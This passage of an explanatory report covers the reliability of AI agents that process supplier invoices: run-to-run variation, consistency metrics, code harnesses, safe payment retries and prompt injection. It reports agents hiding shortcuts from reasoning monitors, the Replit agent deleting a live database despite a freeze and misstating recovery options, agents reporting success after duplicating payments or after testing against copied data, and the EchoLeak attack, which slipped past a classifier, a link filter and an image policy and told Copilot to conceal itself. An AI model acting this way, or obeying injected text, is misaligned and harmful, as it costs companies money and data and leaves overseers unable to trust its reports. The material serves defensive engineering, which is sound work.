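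If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, from 1,000 to 1,260, those mentioned in the reasoning would fall from 888 to about 801, and the unmentioned ones would rise from 112 to about 459. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would conclude that shortcuts were becoming less common.

The run was not part of any model that Google released, so its percentages don't show how often the models companies buy conceal their shortcuts. Most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning even at the end of the run, so the reasoning is worth checking for signs of problems. But a buyer usually can't tell whether a model's training included similar pressure, and so can't treat reasoning that mentions no problems as evidence that nothing went wrong.

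This weakness also affects failure attribution. When Xu and Gao removed the reasoning from one set of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 became less accurate at finding the faulty step, dropping from 58.8% to 15.1%. Methods that depend so heavily on reasoning may miss errors that an agent doesn't mention. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their record, partly because its form varies between models and versions and partly for privacy. Instead, they store the proposed action and the sources the agent used.

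For the furniture payment, an auditor can compare what the agent wrote about the supplier database with its tool calls. If the record is complete and contains no database lookup before the agent proposed the payment at 09:14, the agent did not check the account number in that run, whatever it wrote in its reasoning.

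## Why the same request can give different outcomes, and how that is measured

An auditor investigating the June dispute might give the agent the March invoice again to see whether it would still pay €4,180 to the account ending in 2291. One rerun would be weak evidence, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. The variation has at least five sources: random sampling, rounding, changing tools and data, unclear instructions, and unannounced updates.

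### Random sampling and rounding

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, tested this by asking an open model to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City", and more differences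 followed.

The same request can give different outcomes because of rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, the answer is 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

The order in which a model's calculations add numbers together depends on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software splits up the arithmetic differently for different batch sizes. In an example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the software might compute (a+b)+(c+d) on two processors when the batch holds one request, but add a, b, c and d in sequence on one processor when it holds four. The totals can differ in their last digits. When two tokens are almost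 equally probable, that difference can change which one the model picks, and this affects the rest of the output because every later token depends on the ones before it.

The invoice agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the same server. It can also depend on the number and version of the graphics chips, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The effect is stronger in reasoning models because they write a long chain of thought before they answer, so their output has more chances to diverge.

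### Batch-invariant inference and its cost

Batch-invariant inference makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched it on, all 1,000 texts were identical. This method is slower because the software can no longer choose the fastest way to split each calculation. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one component. The same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, a program for running models on servers.

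Later measurements showed a larger slowdown. Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant calculation can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of 11 requests in which only one needed deterministic output, yet throughput fell by 56% for all of them. It proposes generating text the fast way, checking it against a deterministic calculation and redoing whatever differs. *MarginGate* (2026) reduces the checking by verifying a token only when another token scored almost as high.

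CoRun keeps the fast calculations and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each new prompt alone, then generates the replies in batches of constant size, filling empty places with dummy entries. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant calculation. The method suits busy servers because dummy entries waste work. With a single active request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than batch-invariant calculation.

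A company that rents a model over the internet can't install any of this itself, and installing it wouldn't make a whole agent repeatable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer desktop. Each model attempted every task three times at temperature zero with batch-invariant inference. Compared with ordinary random sampling, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three models still solved some tasks in one run and failed them in another, presumably because the screen was never exactly the same.

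### Changing data, unclear requests and silent updates

Tools can return different answers to the same query. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) point to search engines that shuffle their results, outdated stock figures and services whose answers depend on the session. They calculate that if each of six steps in a purchase works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 53% of the time, falling to 26% if each step works 80% of the time.

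Ding and Wang work at Alibaba, and their paper argues a position without testing it. Their calculation also assumes that steps fail independently. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on chains of up to 20 dependent tasks. On the longest chains, agents succeeded 33 percentage points more often than multiplying the success rates of the separate tasks would predict. Multiplication can therefore badly overstate how fast errors accumulate.

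Even changes unrelated to the task can affect the outcome. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5's barely changed.

An unclear request such as "pay what we owe Larsen" has more than one reasonable reading, and the invoice agent might choose a different one each time. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the benchmark's instructions to spell out what counted as success. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5, from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude and from 35.7% to 38.2% for Kimi. They took the missing details from the benchmark's grading scripts, which a clerk doesn't have, so gains in an office could be smaller. A finance department can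 still write down whether "owe" includes disputed amounts.

Even with clear instructions, an agent may choose a different plan each time. The researchers extracted a plan from earlier runs and gave it to the agent for later ones. GPT-5's reliability rose to 65.1% over two rounds. Claude's fell to 63.2% after the first round and recovered only to 66.2%, so giving an agent a plan doesn't always make it more reliable.

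Finally, a vendor can change the model or its serving software without changing the product's name. CoRun's guarantee covers only identical model weights, hardware, software and settings, so it no longer holds after such an update. The version fields in an audit trail will show only the changes a vendor announces. To catch the others, the accounts department could rerun a fixed set of old invoices every week. It would first need to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed, or it would mistake ordinary variation for an update.

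### Four meanings of a deterministic outcome

A vendor who promises "deterministic outcomes" could mean any of four things. For the furniture invoice, they would be:

| Property | What every run would have in common |
|---|---|
| Identical text | The same words and tool calls, character for character |
| Identical steps | The same lookups and the same payment call, in the same order |
| Identical result | €4,180 sent once to the account ending in 2291 |
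| Correct result | The amount the company really owed, sent to the supplier's real account |

Batch-invariant inference only ensures that the model gives the same output for the same input. A workflow, which fixes the steps in code, can repeat the same steps even when the model's output varies. Identical steps make an agent easier to audit, but they don't guarantee an identical result, and sometimes the result should differ. If a buyer cancelled the purchase order overnight, the same lookup should lead to a different decision.

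Accounts staff mostly care about the last two properties, and benchmarks of business tasks increasingly focus on them too. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent by the final state of the databases it worked on and accepts any valid route to that state. An agent can still produce the same wrong result every time. Ding and Wang point out that tools can return the same false answer to every query. If the supplier database holds an old account number, a perfectly repeatable agent will send every payment for that supplier to the wrong account.

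### pass^k and outcome consistency

Developers often test an agent by running each task once and reporting the average, which can hide how much results vary between runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet model on 87 tasks, running each one five times. The model succeeded at least once on 24 tasks, but every time on only 12.

Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k runs, averaged over all tasks. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance for that task is pᵏ. Researchers estimate it as the share of all possible sets of k recorded runs that contain only successes. For example, if four of five runs succeeded, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

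Pass@k looks similar to pass^k but measures nearly the opposite. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for a single task. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. If a vendor advertises pass@k for a payment agent, that figure is less relevant than pass^k.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a second measure, outcome consistency. If an agent passes a task with probability p, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The task's score is 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25, which simplifies to (2p − 1)², and the paper averages these scores over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

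Suppose a company is choosing between two invoice agents that each succeed 90% of the time on average. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every kind of invoice, while Agent B always succeeds on 90% of the kinds and always fails on the rest.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |

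If the 400 daily requests are spread evenly over the kinds of invoice, both agents will get about 40 wrong each day. The company can do more about agent B's errors, because once it learns that B always fails on, say, credit notes, it can send those to a clerk. No such rule helps with agent A, whose errors could turn up on any invoice. But as the last row shows, A may succeed if it tries again, whereas B will fail again in the same way. Retrying only helps if a program can recognise a bad draft payment before the money is sent.

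Outcome consistency records only whether each run succeeds or fails, so an agent that pays a different wrong account on every run scores a perfect 1. Using only a few runs also inflates the score. Over five runs, agent A would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded half the time at random would score about 0.2 instead of 0. Figures from the study's early drafts aren't comparable with the final ones, because the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website by the same researchers, explains the correction.

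### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues, all at Princeton, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second, τ-bench, simulates customer service, and they kept 26 of its airline tasks that other researchers had checked for grading errors. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

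The twelve metrics fall into four groups. Consistency covers outcomes, the mix and order of actions, and the resources used. Robustness measures how well an agent performs when tools fail, data formats change or requests are reworded. Predictability measures how closely the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and on GAIA the first two were no more reliable than their predecessors. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while the combined consistency score ranged only from 0.69 to 0.84.

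Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. The metric probably explains part of the pattern, because an agent that fails every time also counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85.

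Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many did worse when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. An invoice agent might therefore handle "pay this" and "settle this" differently. On τ-bench, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges or refunds.

The claim of small gains needs some caution. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and most models were already near the maximum for robustness to failing tools and changed formats, so the total had less room to rise. Each benchmark also used only one harness, and 26 airline tasks are a small sample. The weak progress in consistency is more convincing than the trend in the combined score.

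### Results for newer models

Two benchmarks test models released since the Princeton study on work closer to invoices. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), each model attempted each financial audit task eight times. Li and colleagues' benchmark has 507 business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and system access requests, with 20 attempts at each.

| Benchmark | Model | Average of single runs | Every run succeeds |
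|---|---|---|---|
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 31% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
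| Li and colleagues, 20 runs | Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

Ranking agents by average success doesn't show how their results hold up over repeated runs. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are real examples of agents A and B. Both succeed 29% of the time on the audit tasks, but GLM-5.2 succeeds on largely the same tasks each time, while Kimi K3 solves almost no task eight times in a row. In the business tasks, GPT-6 Astra trails Claude Opus 5 by eight points on single runs but by less than one point over all 20 runs.

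The gap between occasional and dependable success can be wide. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, solved 89% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but 11% in all 20. In the computer-use study, an agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten. Li and colleagues also found that many failed runs made valid changes to the databases and ended normally, so a lack of error messages is poor evidence of success.

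### Whether better models will make this work unnecessary

Until accuracy reaches 100%, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 do, so reliability is worth measuring separately. Some people object that this is unnecessary because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect agents, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

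Wan and colleagues' results for 19 models partly support the idea that more capable models are more reliable. Frontier models scored only 1.8 to 3.8 points lower for succeeding in all five runs than for the average single run, while small models lost far more. But scores for succeeding at least once in five attempts differed by only seven points across the models, compared with 44 points for succeeding every time. A buyer who looked only at best attempts would think the models nearly interchangeable.

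The objection is also stronger when accuracy is very high. For a given average accuracy, pass^8 is lowest when the agent is equally likely to fail on every task. An invoice agent that is right 99.5% of the time must therefore have a pass^8 of at least 96% and an outcome consistency of at least 0.98, so neither measure adds much information.

At 400 requests a day, that agent would still make about two errors daily, and the company would need to know whether they always occurred on the same kind of invoice or could occur on any invoice.

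## Putting the process in code to make outcomes repeatable

A company can make an agent's results more repeatable by moving decisions from the model into code. The code can do as little as check the format of the model's output, or as much as run the whole process without a model.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in code

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing it. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The system was under a "code and action freeze", and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data himself.

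The freeze left the agent able to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced in a post quoted by NDTV that Replit would automatically separate development and live databases "to prevent this categorically". An agent that can reach only the development database can't delete live data, even if it ignores every instruction.

Suppose the finance director freezes all payments for three days at year-end. An instruction in the invoice agent's prompt to stop payments could fail, as Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent did. If the payment service rejects every call until 3 January, the freeze holds whatever the model does.

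*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to an agent's whole process. Looping, branching and ordering steps each have a correct result that ordinary code produces every time, whereas a model picks its next step by sampling. In the paper's example, an agent must fetch eight web pages and summarise each one. A model controlling the loop might fetch one page twice, skip another or stop early, but three lines of code would visit all eight. The model would then only write the summaries.

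### From a fixed format to a fixed sequence

The simplest method is a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of each. For the furniture invoice, the schema might require a supplier, an invoice number, a currency, an account number and an amount in digits. If the model returns "about four thousand euros" as the amount, the harness rejects the output and prompts the model again. But a schema checks only the form of an output, so the harness would still accept €41,800 when the correct amount is €4,180.

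Checks on values catch some of these errors by comparing the output with other data. Code can test whether the amount matches the purchase order, whether the account number matches the supplier database and whether the company has already paid that invoice number. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) used this method in a simulated task where an agent records an invoice, described in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*. Their check requires the row to exist and hold the right invoice number and amount, since a check for the row alone would pass a half-written record. They note that software can't infer such conditions from a tool's definition, so someone who knows the business has to write them.

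Neither method controls what the agent does next. The harness can do this by dividing the job into states and permitting one tool in each. While the invoice agent is in the "match" state, it can only look up purchase orders, so it can't send a payment even if the invoice contains an instruction to pay.

A state machine goes further and fixes the order of steps for the whole task. For invoices, the steps might be read, match, check, approve, pay and record, and if any step fails, the invoice goes to a clerk. The harness also limits retries. If the model fails three times to extract a valid amount, for example, the harness passes the invoice to the clerk. The model still reads the invoice and fills in the details, but it no longer chooses the steps.

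### What one experiment measured

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether these constraints make agents more repeatable. One task was to calculate expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and the other was to sort ten contract clauses by keyword. Two small open models attempted both tasks 100 times under each condition. The first version of the harness combined a four-state machine, one tool per state, checks on each tool's output and limited retries.

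The table gives the reproducibility rate, which is the share of runs whose complete record exactly matches the most common record in that group.

| Task | Model | No harness | First harness | Harness with fixed-format plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.980 |
| Contract clauses | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.000 |
| Loan losses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.000 |
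| Contract clauses | Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.000 |

The first harness significantly improved reproducibility in one of the four cases and worsened it in two. Dhage traced this to the plan that the model wrote in its own words before starting work. Successful runs had almost identical tool calls, states and final outputs with or without the harness, so whether two records matched depended on the wording of the plan. For example, "load_document" counted as different from "Load Document". The two declines therefore reflect which phrasing happened to be common in each batch and don't show that the work became less reliable.

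In the second version, the model had to submit its plan as a list of states and tools, and the harness checked the list before allowing any tool call. Reproducibility rose to 1.000 in three cases and 0.980 in the fourth, where the model failed to call a required tool in two runs.

Much of this gain comes from how the harness recorded plans. Once a plan passed the check, the harness stored a standard version instead of the model's text, which removed any differences in wording. Gemma's rate of 0.38 didn't mean that 62% of its runs had done the job differently, and at least 97% of runs gave the right answer in every condition. The agents already acted so consistently that the experiment had little room to show an improvement. An accounts department that measures its own agent should compare tool calls and payments, not the wording of plans.

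Runs with the full harness used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than runs without a harness. The harness made Qwen 14% to 25% faster but Gemma 41% to 47% slower, perhaps because more of Gemma's plans failed the check, though Dhage did not count them. Both tasks followed a single path, whereas processing invoices is less straightforward. Larger models may also respond differently.

### Programs that a model writes once

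The strictest method uses a model to write a program, which then handles each case with no model in control. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written specification of the process. A model writes 20 to 50 lines of business logic, which the system inserts into a tested template. The system then scans the code for security flaws, checks its syntax, runs it on test cases and compares its results with known correct answers. If a check fails, the model receives the errors and rewrites the code.

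They tested this on 400 tasks that require choosing the right function and filling in its inputs, and 384 of the programs worked. The other 16 ran without errors but gave wrong results, and were found only by comparing those results with known answers. A company without a set of correctly processed invoices to test against could have put such programs into use.

Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 tokens each time, so the program uses fewer tokens overall after about 17 runs. The program also returned an answer in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for the model.

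Trooskens and colleagues also ran tests on 5,680 invoice documents with varied layouts and poor scans. A program with no model correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and total, so they built a version in which code follows fixed steps and calls a model to read the fields.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without a model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 ms |
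| Program that calls a model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 s |
| Model alone | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 s |

Putting the steps in code improved the line items but not the key fields. One key field in five was wrong, so a company would still need value checks and a clerk to back them up. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and newer models may read invoices better. Retries also made some cases very slow, which the median doesn't show, and raised the program's average time to 10.3 seconds.

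García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows*, build the program from records of successful agent runs. A second agent reads the records and writes a workflow with three types of step:

- EXECUTE runs ordinary code, such as a purchase-order lookup.
- DECIDE asks a model to choose from a fixed set of answers, such as which of five known suppliers sent an email. An answer outside the set stops the run.
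- GENERATE lets a model write freely, for instance to draft a reply to the supplier. The text can't determine which step comes next.

One test of a system that builds workflows from recorded runs used three recurring requests in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. One request was to move an alarm and switch off the others. Workflows built from 46 recorded runs solved all 30 new cases, while the original agent solved 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. After 31 to 50 uses, the savings covered the cost of building the workflows, including the recorded runs.

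The saving was small because an average agent run cost only about a quarter of a cent, so 400 runs a day would cost roughly a dollar. A more expensive model would increase the saving, but an accounts department may care more about being able to inspect the workflow before it runs.

The number of recorded runs also matters. Workflows built from a single run solved only 4 of 10 new alarm cases and 2 of 10 new song-removal cases, because they included details specific to that run. A workflow built from one payment in euros might pay every supplier in euros. Workflows built from three runs solved all ten cases of each task. García-Carrasco and colleagues ensured that every wording in their test also appeared in the recorded runs, so the results show that the workflows can handle new data, but not whether they can handle new kinds of request.

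Testing a workflow can also go wrong. In an early attempt, the agent copied the data from its recorded runs into the program, tested the program against that copy and reported success. When the researchers repeated the process properly, the same records produced workflows of different sizes, all of which passed. A company that rebuilds its workflow should therefore review and test the new version, even if the source records haven't changed.

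### Retrying a payment safely

Suppose the harness sends the €4,180 payment and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the harness tries again, it may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the supplier may never get the money.

The usual solution is idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The payment company Stripe describes its method in *Advanced error handling*. The customer's software attaches a unique key to each payment request, and if the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the stored result without paying twice. It keeps keys for at least 24 hours. After that, a repeated request could cause a second payment, so Stripe tells customers to stop retrying and find out what happened. Stripe also rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. If the clerk cuts the payment to €3,760 after the connection drops, the harness must check whether the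 first payment went through before it sends the new one.

An agent that checks whether the payment arrived before trying again can still pay twice if the first request is still in progress. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 simulated runs involving services such as billing and email. When an action had taken effect but the confirmation was lost, frontier models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the original request was still in progress, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because the check found nothing, so they sent the request again and both went through.

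Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Until a delayed request takes effect, the agent can't tell it from a lost one. An agent that eventually retries lost requests will therefore also retry a delayed one if the delay is long enough. Waiting works only when the longest possible delay is known.

Keys made a large difference to the four models tested with and without them:

| What happened to the first request | Duplicated when few services accept keys | Duplicated when all accept keys |
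|---|---|---|
| Completed, but the confirmation was lost | 9% | 4% |
| Still in progress when the agent checked | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 7% |

Most of the remaining duplicates after a delay occurred because the agent sent its first attempt without a key. Agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they duplicated something, so a company can't rely on an agent to report a double payment.

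The harness should create the keys, because models don't reliably reuse them. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied how agents that write and run code recover when the code fails after some of its changes have taken effect. It estimates that 24.6% of the agents' recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%). In a small pilot with one model, asking the model to label each operation did not measurably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated operations new labels.

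Software could instead derive the key from the contents of the request. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have matched every harmful change in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 recoveries, most of them harmless, it would also have matched changes that the task required. For example, two monthly rent payments can both be required even though they have the same payee and amount. It is safer for the harness to assign one key to each planned payment and save it before sending the request.

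Keys prevent repeats but not first-time mistakes. Of the 30 harmful recoveries, 20 duplicated something, 4 deleted data and 6 made a wrong new change, such as ordering the wrong product. A payment to the wrong account would have a valid key, so the harness still needs to check the account number.

### Resuming after a crash

The harness can also crash, for example after a clerk has approved the payment but before the harness has sent it. Durable execution saves the result of each completed step so that the program can resume where it stopped. A conventional system often replays the process from the start, which relies on every step giving the same result. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that an agent's steps may give different results, and proposes logging every model output and tool response so that a replay can reuse them. After a restart, the harness would then use the model's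 original reading of the furniture invoice and the clerk's saved approval.

A crash can also happen after the bank has paid but before the harness has saved the result. The saved log then can't show whether the payment happened (*Nexus*, 2026). In the paper's crash tests, all six runs that combined a log with idempotency at the receiving service finished without repeating an action.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) deliberately crashed a test system to measure what each safeguard contributes. With every safeguard on, the system duplicated none of 200 actions after crashes and repeated requests, whereas simpler versions duplicated 117. Without its own log of actions, it still duplicated nothing, but it had no record of completing 170 actions that had taken effect. When Xu restored the log but stopped the system from checking with the receiving service, all 100 crashes that followed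 a completed action left the outcome unknown. A company using that version for payments would avoid paying twice, but it couldn't tell a supplier whether it had paid.

The full set of safeguards processed actions at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest version. That would be a serious problem for a busy online service but probably not for 400 payments a day. Xu tested one system on single machines with a simulated service, so a real bank connection could behave differently. If the outcome is still unknown, the harness should hold the payment for investigation. The system in *Agent libOS* (2026) does this, blocking automatic retries until there is enough evidence of what happened.

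### The case for leaving an agent free

A fixed process handles only the cases its designers anticipated. When the supplier writes that three of the twelve chairs arrived broken, a workflow without a branch for damaged goods will either stop or pay the full amount. Stopping is safe, but if it happens on 5% of invoices, the clerk gets 20 extra cases a day.

Someone also has to maintain the code when tax rates, suppliers or company policies change. This may be harder when a model wrote the code. In Trooskens and colleagues' study, model-written programs scored 23.8 on a standard measure of how many separate paths the code contains, compared with 8 for human-written code.

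The outputs of model steps inside a workflow still vary from run to run. A schema won't catch a misread amount that looks plausible, and a new model version may read invoices differently. Trooskens and colleagues did not measure how accuracy changes over long use.

Code also repeats its mistakes exactly. If it adds the delivery charge twice, it will overpay every invoice that has one, while an agent might make that mistake only occasionally. A mistake this regular is easier to notice, though, and once someone has fixed the code, the company can find and correct every affected payment.

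Qi and colleagues argue that a stronger model can't remove the need for code, because small error rates add up over many steps. But workflows fail too, and how often depends on how many real cases they cover. At 400 invoices a day, an agent that is right 99.5% of the time makes two errors and may not flag them, while a workflow that stops on 5% of invoices sends 20 to the clerk. If value checks would catch most of the agent's errors, the agent may be the better choice.

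Capable agents can also respond sensibly without a fixed procedure. When a service in Li's simulation gave frontier agents no way to check whether an action had happened, they asked a human operator in 87% of cases. They duplicated fewer actions with such services than with services they could check, where they often trusted out-of-date results.

Qi and colleagues, however, report that code control helped a capable model on a computer-use benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their system completed 80.0% of tasks that involved several applications, compared with 60.2% for the same model on the public leaderboard. The two set-ups probably differed in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of code control. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be better than code at directing exploratory work with no known structure, and Trooskens and colleagues likewise recommend agents when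 nobody can specify the process in advance.

Invoice processing contains both kinds of work, and a company can divide it accordingly. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe PreAct, a system that replays a compiled procedure on a computer screen and returns control to the agent when the screen doesn't match the expected one. An accounts department could run routine invoices through the workflow and give cases like the broken chairs to an agent. The agent could read the emails and delivery notes in any order, but its proposed payment would re-enter the workflow at the "check" state and need the same account check, approval and payment key as any other. After a few dozen damage claims, the company could use the agent's runs to build a new branch of the workflow.

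## Prompt injection and defences that detect or resist it

Even in a workflow with fixed steps, a model has to read each invoice, and anyone who knows the accounts department's email address can send one. An attacker can therefore hide instructions to the model in an invoice. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in material the agent reads while working. Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the instructions to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection from a jailbreak, in which the users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules.

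### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

The harness sends the model one sequence of tokens containing the system prompt, the clerk's request and the text of the invoice. Special markers show where each part begins, but the markers are tokens too. In training, the model learned to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing in the calculation stops the invoice from influencing the next tool call. It has to have some influence, because the call uses the amount and invoice number.

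Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, named after SQL, the language of database commands. Suppose a program builds a search command by pasting in whatever supplier name a visitor types. A visitor can type a name followed by a second command that deletes the supplier table, and the database may run both. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot for the name and sends the name separately. The database works out the command's structure without the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a value.

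This works because SQL has a strict grammar, so the database can determine what the command is before it reads any outside data. A language model has no separate stage for reading the command. Reddy and Gujral (2025) add in *EchoLeak* that checking inputs against a schema doesn't reliably help, because natural language is too flexible. The company also can't tell its agent to ignore every request in an invoice. The supplier's note about the broken chairs is both information and a request to reduce the total, and the agent has to act on it.

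In the earlier invoice example, the hidden line of white text might be a false notice that the supplier has changed banks. The model then outputs one tool call to change the supplier's details and another to pay the new account. The harness carries out both unless a rule or check stops it.

A fraudster could try the same lie on a clerk. But a fraudster can also use injected text to request actions unrelated to the invoice, such as searching the mailbox for contracts and attaching them to the auditor's monthly email. A model may comply with such a request even though a clerk would find it absurd.

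### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. They called the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately. Microsoft deployed a fix in May and disclosed the flaw in June.

The attacker only had to send an email. When an employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve that email along with internal documents. The email's instructions made Copilot put details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded images automatically, so it requested that address and sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

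Reddy and Gujral describe how the attack got past three safeguards:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The researchers worded the email as an ordinary business request to a human reader, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them.
- A browser policy allowed images only from approved domains. One approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other addresses on request, so the attack went through that service.

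The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't show the employee where the problem came from. Copilot couldn't send email, so a security review that looked only at its tools might have concluded that it had no way to send data out. The invoice agent could leak data through similar overlooked routes, for example if the clerk's approval screen displays images from the web.

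EchoLeak was a demonstration against a live product, and Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both scores measure how severe an attack could be.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden instructions in an email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own network logs. OpenAI had fixed the vulnerability by early August 2025.

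### Attacks in the second half of 2026

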